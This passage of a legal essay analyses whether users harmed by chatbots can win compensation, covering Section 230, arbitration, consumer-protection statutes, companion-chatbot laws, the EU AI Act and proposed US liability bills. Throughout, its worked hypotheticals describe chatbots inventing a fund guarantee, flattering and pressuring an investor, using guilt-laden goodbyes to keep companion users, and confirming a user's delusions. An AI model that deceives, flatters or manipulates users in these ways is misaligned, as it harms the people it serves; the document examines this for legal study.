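Companies continue to raise the First Amendment. Google's motion in the Gavalas case warned of "difficult" First Amendment questions, according to MLex. In October 2026, a woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

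### Section 230 and whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American internet companies a separate defence. Courts cannot treat them as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone defames you on Facebook, you can sue that person but not Meta. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* lists three conditions for this defence: the company runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else provided that information.

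The dispute over chatbots mostly concerns the third condition. A model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, so a company can argue that it only processes what others provide. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* defends extending the protection to generative AI. It draws on a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for recommending terrorist content, because the platform's algorithm passively delivered what users had posted.

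The opposing argument, that a chatbot is itself the content provider, seems stronger. Brown makes it in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* and reports that Chris Cox, who helped write section 230, agrees that the section does not protect AI output. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, adds that people also speak by rearranging words they have heard or read before, and that nobody thinks this excuses them from defamation. If a chatbot invents a story about a mayor closing two libraries, there is no other author to sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view of AI-generated content at a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Congress has not settled the matter. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity under section 230.

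On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two cases brought by people who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Seeborg dismissed the claim under section 230. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had written some of the false text and made some of the images. Seeborg refused to apply section 230 because that content was Meta's own creation, even though the fraudsters had prompted it. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests one reading of *Bouck* in which section 230 does not protect new material from a model but might protect material that the model copies word for word.

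Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it knew nothing about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. He thought a company that chose to use software could not claim it "had no idea what was going on". According to the blog, he did not properly address when a company knows what its machines have processed. If other judges agree with him, a chatbot company will find it harder to deny knowing what is in its chat logs.

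The *Bouck* investors lost in June anyway. A federal law, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, bars most large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying nationally traded securities. The investors' case fell under that law because they argued that Meta had helped write the false statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. The Act does not stop one investor from suing alone, but few people can afford to.

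In September 2026, a federal judge in California found that section 230 barred users' claims that Google had advertised its Play Store as safe while the store offered many "pig butchering" apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. In a pig butchering scam, fraudsters gain a victim's trust before stealing the victim's money. The judge let the users amend their claims. Other people had made those apps, but if Google's own chatbot spent three weeks winning a user's trust and then recommended a worthless fund, no outside fraudster would have written the chatbot's words. Section 230 would probably not protect Google in that case, though the user would still have to find a tort that covers the loss.

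### Contracts, costs and evidence

Most users accept a company's terms of service before their first conversation. If the terms limit the company's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is larger, an investor who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $30,000 loss. But California does not let companies exclude liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. In Britain, a business cannot use its terms to escape liability to a consumer for death or personal injury, including mental illness, caused by negligence. It can sometimes limit liability for financial loss if the term is fair. In both places, the users with the weakest tort claims also have the least protection against these limits.

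The terms may bind the company much less than they bind its users. The *Bouck* investors argued that Meta had broken its own rules against fraudulent advertisements. Judge Seeborg read those rules as duties for users, and Meta's statements about fighting fraud as aspirations.

Many American terms of service also require arbitration, a private hearing before an arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a man sued for defamation over answers from Bing's chatbot, and in October 2024 a federal judge put the case on hold for arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions create no precedent and are often confidential, so later claimants learn little from them. Some people can avoid the terms. Suzanne Adams's estate could argue that she never agreed to any, and minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Megan Garcia did for her son.

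Arbitration clauses often ban class actions too, which matters most when each person has lost little. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about a $30.22 charge on phones advertised as free. The US Supreme Court enforced a clause that made them bring their claim alone. Someone who overpaid $15 for a kettle on a chatbot's recommendation would have even less reason to sue alone. Under English law, however, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer who claims £5,000 or less.

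For people who do reach a court, the chat log is unusually good evidence. It may also help the company, for instance if an investor said in the first message that they had already decided to buy. But a court cannot tell from the log what the user would have done after a different conversation. Rerunning the conversation may not help, because a model's replies are partly random and the company may have withdrawn the version involved.

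Claimants in American federal courts must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. State courts can apply looser rules. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), users complained that Google had switched on Gemini in Gmail and other services without their consent, and that Gemini could have gathered financial and medical information from their messages. According to the lawyer Vivian Wen, the judge found no standing because the users described only what Gemini could have accessed, not what it did. They also could not get an order against future harm, because they could turn the feature off. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge let them amend the complaint.

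The investor can show a concrete injury because they lost money. The voter would need at least a log of what the chatbot wrote, and a judge might still find no concrete injury. If a user of a companion app asked a court to ban manipulative goodbyes, the court might tell them that they could delete the app, although a dependent user's complaint is that they cannot bring themselves to delete it.

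## Statutes that compensate harms tort leaves out

Legislatures can create claims that judges have refused to recognise. A statute can allow compensation for financial loss even if the defendant owed no duty of care, or for distress even if the claimant has no illness, and it can remove the need to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Some statutes already do this for consumers, users of companion chatbots and people whose personal data a company has misused, but they help investors most and voters least.

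### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. Under section 236, anyone who suffers loss because of such conduct can recover it from the person responsible. The claimant does not have to prove intent or carelessness and can recover purely financial loss, and damages have no fixed maximum. Section 18 does not apply to financial services, but the Australian Securities and Investments Commission Act 2001 has an almost identical rule for them.

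In Australia, the investor who lost $30,000 after a general-purpose chatbot wrongly described a fund as guaranteed could therefore claim that loss without showing that the chatbot company had taken on responsibility for the advice or that better testing would have caught the mistake.

The company might argue that it only passed on what others had written. This argument worked in *Google Inc v ACCC* (2013), where the High Court of Australia held that Google was not responsible for misleading advertisements beside its search results, because users would understand that the advertisers had made the claims. A chatbot that composes its own answer about a fund is much harder to describe as an intermediary. The company could also point to its warning that answers may be wrong. A warning cannot exclude the statute, but it may prevent an answer from being misleading.

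The investor's carelessness matters less than in a claim for negligent misstatement, where the claimant must have relied on the statement reasonably. In *Henville v Walker* (2001), a developer relied on an estate agent's misleading sale prices and also underestimated his building costs. The High Court let him recover his whole loss. Parliament has since allowed judges to reduce a careless claimant's damages, unless the defendant intended the loss or caused it by fraud.

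The law covers free services because the company only has to be acting in trade or commerce. In 2023, for example, a federal judge ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay 20 million Australian dollars for misleading users of a free app about what it did with their data. The payment was a penalty, but a user who lost money because of such conduct could sue to recover the loss.

If everything the chatbot says is true and leaves no false impression, section 18 does not help the investor. The investor would have to show unconscionable conduct, for which these statutes also allow damages. Harry Kakavas lost his case against the casino partly because he could not show that he was at a special disadvantage. A federal appeal court held in *ACCC v Quantum Housing* (2021) that claimants under the statutes do not always need to show this. But the company's conduct would have to be far outside normal commercial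 behaviour, and a judge may find that praise and an accurate deadline do not meet that standard.

### Pressure in Europe and Britain

European consumer law deals better with manipulation by true statements. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats accurate information as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. It also prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to impair people's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

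The European Court of Justice considered pressure of this kind in *Orange Polska* (2019). A telephone company had its customers sign contracts in front of a courier. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, even if customers had no time to read the terms. It could become aggressive if, for example, the courier warned them that any delay would mean a worse deal. A chatbot that mentions Friday's deadline whenever the investor expresses a doubt behaves somewhat like a courier who gives that warning. It is less clear that praise counts as pressure, or that a chatbot has a position of power over a user who can close the app.

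Since May 2022, article 11a of the directive has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or cancellation of the contract, under conditions each state sets. In Germany, section 9(2) of the Act against Unfair Competition requires a business to compensate a consumer if it intentionally or carelessly uses an unfair practice that leads them into a transaction they would otherwise have avoided. The claim can cover purely financial loss, so it fills part of the gap in section 823(1) of the civil code. It normally expires after a year.

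However, the practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A bank whose chatbot recommends the bank's own fund clearly meets this condition. A company that supplies only the chatbot can argue that it was not promoting the fund, unless the fund's manager paid for the recommendation.

The EU directive also covers free services. The European Commission's guidance treats a decision to keep using a service as a transaction, even if the user gives only data and attention in return. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty about leaving could therefore breach the directive without selling anything. But a user who stays for another hour has lost no money, and the directive does not require states to assign a monetary value to that time.

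British consumers can recover damages for distress more easily. Since 2014, they have had private rights against misleading statements and aggressive practices, but not against misleading omissions. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the surrounding rules in April 2025 but kept these rights until ministers write new ones. A consumer can cancel a contract within 90 days or claim a discount of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on how serious the practice was. They can also claim damages for foreseeable financial loss and for "alarm, distress or physical inconvenience or discomfort", without proving illness or intent. The company can avoid damages, but not the other remedies, by proving that the practice resulted from a mistake or something else beyond its control and that it took all reasonable precautions.

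Consumers have these rights only if they made a contract or a payment, and the unfair practice must have been a significant factor in that decision. The rights also exclude most financial services, so the investor cannot use them to recover the $30,000. The 2024 Act partly makes up for this by letting the Competition and Markets Authority, a public regulator, order companies to compensate consumers without going to court first.

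India's consumer authority has banned several "dark patterns", which are interface designs that undermine people's choices. Kumar and colleagues suggest revisiting the authority's guidelines because chatbots may create new patterns or make old ones worse. They see Indian authorities increasingly acting before consumers are harmed rather than providing remedies afterwards.

### American consumer laws and lost money

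Every American state has a law against deceptive business practices, and nearly all allow private lawsuits. Claimants usually do not have to prove intent, but many states require a loss of money or property, which rules out most claims for distress and all claims for changed beliefs.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property and can recover only what the company took from them. If the investor paid $60 in subscription fees and put $40,000 into someone else's fund, the chatbot company would owe at most the $60. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows full damages, but only to people who bought or leased goods or services, so someone using a free chatbot has no claim. Under New York's law, a claimant can recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. Washington's law requires injury to "business or property", and its courts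 do not count personal injury. Courts in several states have also refused to apply these laws to investments in securities, which could defeat the investor's claim.

State attorneys general can sue without showing that they lost anything themselves. JCOTS reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they promoted ChatGPT in a way that led consumers to think it had clinical expertise. A state that wins may obtain penalties, an order to change the product or, in some cases, money for consumers. A user harmed by the chatbot cannot control whether the state sues or what it settles for.

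### Companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) created the first private claim specifically for harm from companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that a business uses only for customer service. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

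Under California's SB 243, a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can recover legal costs plus either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without having to prove intent. The bill does not define "injury in fact". California's Unfair Competition Law requires both injury in fact and lost money or property, while SB 243 requires only the first, which suggests that distress could be enough.

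The bill also does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company knows that a user is 15 and leaves out all three reminders due in a nine-hour conversation. If each missing reminder is a violation, a user injured as a result could claim $3,000 without proving how much the injury was worth.

SB 243's main limit for adults is that it imposes few duties on operators. It does not prohibit flattery, manipulative goodbyes or encouraging dependency. The companion user knows that the chatbot is a machine and has not mentioned suicide, so the operator has probably not violated the statute.

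California added much stricter duties in September 2026 with Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law's text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires operators to limit children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from praising children excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

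The duties are stricter than under SB 243, but the right to compensation is narrower. A child who suffers actual harm can claim actual damages, but there is no $1,000 minimum award. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". If a chatbot tells a child that they must buy it $60 of virtual gifts to stay friends, the operator may have broken the law, but the child cannot sue over the $60. Prosecutors can obtain up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, but they do not have to give this money to the children.

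SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors. GovBuddy notes that most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, while the new duties towards children begin in July 2027. Children may therefore have neither set of protections for the first half of 2027.

Other states have copied parts of SB 243. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that Oregon and Washington restrict manipulation more directly, but again only for minors. Both states, for example, prohibit chatbots from simulating loneliness or abandonment when a child tries to leave. Washington also prohibits them from giving excessive praise designed to prolong use and from encouraging a child to keep secrets from their parents.

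| Law | Who may sue | Harm required | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation | Injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | The child, a parent on the child's behalf, or prosecutors | For a child's claim, financial harm above $1,000, serious emotional distress or other actual harm | Actual damages; penalties in prosecutors' cases |
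| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation | Loss of money or property, or other injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation, or the attorney general | For a private claim, injury to business or property | Actual damages, which a judge may triple up to $25,000 |
| New York S9051, from January 2027 | The attorney general | None | Up to $25,000 per violation, and other remedies |

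Washington's law has the weakest connection between the harm it addresses and the harm it compensates. Mondaq reports that claimants can recover actual damages under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Because that Act requires injury to business or property, a child whom a chatbot has isolated from friends may have no claim unless the child also spent money. The same child would have a better chance of recovering damages in Oregon, where the law includes the words "other injury."

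New York's law lists 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot behaviour towards minors. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), included flattery and sycophancy, and would have let the attorney general seek damages and the return of users' money. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that possible penalties under the signed law include monetary damages. Gluck told LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) that it is unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

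By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. JCOTS found that most proposals leave enforcement to attorneys general, who are often short of resources. Enforcement by attorneys general may work well for a defect that affects a million children, but they are unlikely to bring a case about one companion chatbot user who abandoned a course.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone into a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

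Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply to manipulation that nobody intended. The article covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and its recitals do not require an intention to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can also apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. It could therefore cover the companion chatbot that learned to ask a personal question at every goodnight.

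The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. The recitals include harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests, so losing three quarters of one's savings should qualify. They also cover harm that builds up over time, but in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) doubts that the Act will prevent the harm from long conversations, in which a chatbot may worsen someone's mental state over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to a machine is not enough, because being told may deepen their trust.

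A company that breaks article 5 of the EU AI Act faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets users complain to a regulator but gives them no right to damages.

In Germany, section 823(2) of the civil code may provide compensation for harms that tort law otherwise leaves out. It requires anyone who breaks a law intended to protect others to compensate them if the person who broke it was at fault. Carelessness normally counts as fault, and purely financial loss is covered if the law was meant to prevent it.

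The diesel emissions scandal shows how valuable this can be. Buyers of cars with illegal emissions software originally had to prove intentional wrongdoing under section 826. In 2023, the European Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving vehicles also protect individual buyers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers of these cars to claim 5% to 15% of the price under section 823(2), even if the manufacturer had only been careless.

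Article 5 seems at least as clearly meant to protect individuals, since it refers to harm to the person whose decision the system distorted. If German judges agree, the investor could recover the $30,000. The companion user would have more difficulty, because German law generally compensates non-financial harm only if it results from injury to certain interests, such as health, or if a statute provides for it.

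The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made claims like these easier to prove. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have left each country to decide which kinds of harm to compensate, so it would not have helped people whose harm their national law does not cover.

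A planned Digital Fairness Act could address dark patterns and addictive design. After a public consultation in 2025, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet give anyone a claim.

### Money for distress under data protection law

Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows compensation for distress even when it does not amount to an illness. Anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" because a company has broken the regulation can claim. The claimant does not have to prove fault, and to avoid liability the company must show that it was not responsible in any way. People can claim even if the service was free.

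The European Court of Justice set the basic rules for compensation under the GDPR in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies, and a man was offended to learn which party it had linked him to. He claimed 1,000 euros for upset and loss of confidence. The court held that a claimant must prove that a breach of the regulation caused damage, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

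In later cases the court accepted that annoyance or a well-founded fear of misuse can be damage, but a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Compensation must make up for the damage, not punish the company, and an apology may sometimes be sufficient. In a 2025 case about police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses, the English Court of Appeal also refused to require a minimum level of seriousness.

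Awards are usually small:

| Case | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Justice, Germany (2024) | Outsiders collected Facebook users' data | About €100 suggested for loss of control alone |
| *Bindl v Commission*, EU General Court (2025) | The Commission's website sent a visitor's IP address to the United States | €400, under parallel rules for EU institutions |
| *Kaminski v Ballymaguire Foods*, Ireland (2023) | Managers showed colleagues security footage of an employee, who was embarrassed and lost sleep | €2,000 |
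| Leipzig Regional Court (2025) | Meta tracked a user across other websites and apps | €5,000 |

These cases weaken the argument that distress is too vague for judges to value, but they do less to address the concern about excessive liability. The Facebook leak affected about six million people in Germany, so €100 each would total €600 million. Few people sue for €100, but EU law now requires every member state to let qualified organisations, such as consumer groups, bring claims for many people at once.

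Article 82 covers manipulation only if the company also broke the data protection rules, as some makers of companion apps may have done. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer five million euros in 2025. The authority found that the company had processed personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not clearly told users what it collected, and had no system for checking their ages. The fine did not go to the users. To get compensation, a user would have to show distress caused by the misuse of their data, not by the chatbot's replies or by missing the chatbot afterwards. These causes are hard to separate if the app used a record of the user's fears to choose what to write.

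### The four cases under these statutes

In this table, we look for each user's best claim in any of the countries covered. All four users are adults, so the American protections for children do not apply.

| User | Most promising claim | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Investor, told of a guarantee that does not exist | Misleading conduct in Australia | $30,000, less any reduction for carelessness |
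| Investor, told only the truth | Aggressive practice in Germany, if the company was promoting the fund | Possibly $30,000, if praise and deadlines count as pressure |
| Companion user | Aggressive practice in Britain | Some subscription fees, and damages for any distress |
| Deluded user without an illness | Misleading conduct in Australia | Lost wages |
| Voter | Misuse of political data under the GDPR | A small sum for any distress |

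The companion user would have to show that the manipulative goodbyes were a significant factor in a decision to pay for another month. This would be easier to show if the chatbot pleaded with the user not to cancel than if it only kept the user talking longer that evening. Even then, British consumer law would not compensate the user for lost friends, and a user who is content could not claim for distress.

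The deluded user could argue that the chatbot's repeated confirmation of the discovery was misleading and led to the loss of the job. The company would reply that the confirmation was only an opinion, but an opinion can mislead if it implies a basis that does not exist, such as having checked the mathematics. The user may do better under this statute without a psychiatric illness. Australian law does not allow claims under section 236 for personal injury caused by misleading conduct, or for losses resulting from that injury, and a recognised psychiatric illness counts as a personal injury. A user who resigned because of a stubborn mistake can therefore recover the lost wages without proving fault, while a user who lost the job because of an illness would have to sue for negligence.

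The voter has a claim only if the company used personal data unlawfully and the voter is upset about that use. For example, the company might have kept a record of the voter's political opinions without a lawful basis and used it to choose arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual makes them only slightly more persuasive, so a chatbot could persuade the voter almost as well without such a record, and then article 82 would not apply.

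## Whether the gaps should be closed, and how

Existing statutes let some investors recover their losses and some distressed users recover small sums, but they do little for the companion user or the voter. Some scholars want judges to widen negligence slightly. Others want legislatures to create new claims, or courts to recognise new kinds of injury. Each proposal would also give claims to people quite unlike our four users, and some of those claims look much less deserving of compensation.

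### A duty modelled on human wrongs

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for American AI developers to take care not to create and release agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. His main examples are fraud and the outrageous infliction of distress. A developer would still be liable only if it had been careless, for instance in testing the model.

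He arrives at this duty by rejecting broader ones. If developers had a general duty not to cause severe distress, OpenAI might owe damages to people who grieved when it withdrew GPT-4o. A general duty not to cause economic loss would also cover far too much. Even a duty not to enable fraud would go too far, he thinks. If a programmer teaches a young person to code and the student uses the skill to defraud people online, the victims should not be able to take the programmer to trial unless she had strong reason to expect the fraud.

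Ramakrishnan thinks a developer differs from the programmer because the developer created the agent and its tendency to misbehave. People who rely on a convincing chatbot also depend on the developer's care, and many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such misbehaviour. His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud.

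That precedent supports a claim against a developer whose own tests showed the model deceiving people. It gives weaker support if the model had shown no sign of dishonesty. The voluntary promises to governments are an awkward basis for a duty, because if they lead to liability, lawyers will advise other companies not to make them.

The investor who was told of a non-existent guarantee has the best chance of compensation under this duty. A salesman who invents a guarantee commits deceit, but one who honestly misremembers a prospectus does not, so a judge would have to decide which one the model resembled. Ramakrishnan mostly asks whether the model behaved as a human wrongdoer would. On that test, it would matter if the model had noted in its written reasoning that the fund had no guarantee. But at one point he imagines the model as "a human with the requisite mental state". If judges assume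 the dishonest state of mind, almost any false statement could count as fraud, and the duty would become nearly as broad as the ones he rejects. The stricter reading, which looks at how the model behaved, fits his argument better.

The duty he proposes also requires that the victim relied on the model reasonably. He leaves open whether developers should be liable for unjustified reliance, though he thinks that would bring back the problem of indeterminate liability. This gap matters for victims of manipulation, because a skilled manipulator gets people to rely on things they should have checked.

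### Letting a jury infer carelessness

A claimant who establishes a duty must still prove that the developer was careless, which usually requires expert evidence about training and testing. Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury without that evidence if the claimant proves that the model clearly misbehaved. The jury could then find for either side. Judges already apply a similar rule to some accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how the warehouse keeper had been careless.

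Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for misbehaviour and would let judges use either or both. A model misbehaves under the first test when it does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, and under the second when it violates a clear safety expectation that users or third parties hold. He thinks both would cover a chatbot that confirms a man's delusion that his family wants to murder him. The second test seems to fit better, because a friend who agreed with the man would not necessarily break any law.

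His main reason for the rule is that claimants may struggle to find independent experts. Many specialists have worked for AI companies and may still own shares in them, and outside testers need the companies' permission to examine their models.

The comparison with the barrel is imperfect because barrels rarely fall out of the windows of careful warehouse keepers, while even a carefully tested model will misbehave occasionally over a billion conversations. Jurors who read one appalling conversation could wrongly conclude that the model was badly tested. But the company could respond with its testing records, and it is reasonable to make it explain what it did, since nobody else knows.

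The rule would help the deluded user prove carelessness, but the user would still need a duty that covers distress or lost wages. Ramakrishnan's new duty probably covers neither, because friendly agreement is far from outrageous conduct.

### What people may do to each other

A more basic limit of Ramakrishnan's duty is that manipulation short of fraud is usually not a tort when humans do it. A salesman who spends three weeks praising a customer's judgement and truthfully mentioning Friday's deadline does not owe damages for that alone. Neither does a lonely host who begs a guest to stay another hour, or a campaign volunteer who tells a voter a false story about closed libraries. The investor who heard only the truth, the companion user and the voter would therefore recover nothing under the duty.

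One could reply that the law tolerates these things from people partly because a person can do only so much of them, since the host gets tired and the salesman has other customers. A company's companion chatbot can send pleas to a million people every night, and the company can measure which plea works best. This is a good reason to regulate chatbots more strictly than people. But it goes beyond Ramakrishnan's argument that a victim should not lose a claim merely because a machine did what a human fraudster would have done.

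Ramakrishnan suggests that judges could also borrow from contract law, for example when a customer loses money by relying on a chatbot's offer that the shop does not have to honour. His method might extend a little further, to the doctrine of undue influence or the standards that apply to therapists and financial advisers. The result would depend heavily on how the company sold the chatbot, since a therapist is a fair comparison for a chatbot sold for emotional support but not for a general-purpose one.

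### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would change much more. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, emotional distress and any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Claimants would not need to show a physical injury or a psychiatric illness.

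Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. For a design claim, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. But the bill counts unexpected behaviours as part of a system's design, so a company would find it harder to argue that it had not designed the flattery. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would defeat a clause limiting the investor's recovery to $240.

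The AI LEAD bill would let individuals, groups of individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could sue even over harm that happened before the bill became law. States could keep stronger protections.

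This would help both versions of the investor. Even the investor who heard only the truth has a financial injury, and could argue that a less flattering model was a reasonable alternative. The deluded user could claim for distress and lost wages without a diagnosis. The companion user could argue that manipulative goodbyes are an "offensive distortion" of behaviour, which the bill does not explain. The voter could make the same argument about how they voted, but a judge would probably be reluctant to call political persuasion highly offensive, and might well find that the First Amendment protects it.

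Supporters of the AI LEAD Act want it to cover ordinary financial harm. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* mentions incorrect financial advice and automated decisions that cause economic damage. But the bill goes well beyond chatbots. It covers any software that helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods", which could include a tax calculator or a route planner. It also counts losses that result from harm to someone else. If an investor lost money on a chatbot's advice and stopped paying rent, the landlord could try to claim the rent from the chatbot company, and a judge could reject the claim only by finding the connection too remote.

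BillTrack50's *US S2937* shows no progress since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Other bills

Other federal proposals have less to do with manipulation. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, that would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October to make companies civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents. Later that month, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan published a draft "CLAIM Act" to make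 it easier for third parties to sue developers. The act could help a stranger defrauded by an AI agent, provided the final text covers purely financial loss.

Congress rarely passes AI bills. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without the subject's consent.

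Florida's attempts to regulate AI have failed. *HB 659* (Florida Senate) would have allowed private lawsuits over companion chatbots, but it died in a House subcommittee on 13 March 2026. A broader bill would have let parents control their children's conversations with chatbots. It passed the Senate by 35 votes to 2 (WUSF, *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026) but died in the House on the same day as HB 659. In April the Senate passed a refiled version by 37 votes to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The House speaker refused to consider it in a special session that he wanted to reserve for redrawing electoral districts (WLRN, *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills*, 2026).

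Michigan's Senate Bill 760 would bar companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably undermine their safety, wellbeing or development. According to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, minors or their guardians could sue for damages, and companies could face fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The Senate passed the bill 20 to 17 on 29 April 2026. The legal database Ungovr lists it as pending in a House committee, and it will lapse unless the House passes it before the session ends in December.

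Michigan Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats Stand Up to Big Tech, Pass Stronger Online Protections* (2026) presents the bill as a way to keep children away from chatbots that can encourage self-harm, illegal activity or sexual conversations. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told senators that the bill was unconstitutional and would expose businesses to unpredictable liability. The bill's reference to a child's "development" is vague, since almost any close friendship with a chatbot might affect it. Our four users could not rely on the Michigan bill because they are all adults.

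### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated and that the law should protect part of it. He is cautious about a general legal right because it could easily be vague and too broad. It might cover a parent who uses guilt to get a child to visit, or a campaign advertisement with sinister music. He prefers to start by banning particular practices, and compares some of them to theft because they take people's money without real consent.

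The comparison with theft fits some of these users better than others. The companion app takes the user's time and a subscription fee, and manipulative goodbyes are easy to describe in a statute. The investor's $40,000 went to a fund, so if the chatbot company had no connection with the fund, the company took only the subscription fee. Nobody took anything from the deluded user, except perhaps a subscription fee. The voter still has the vote, although someone else may have benefited from it.

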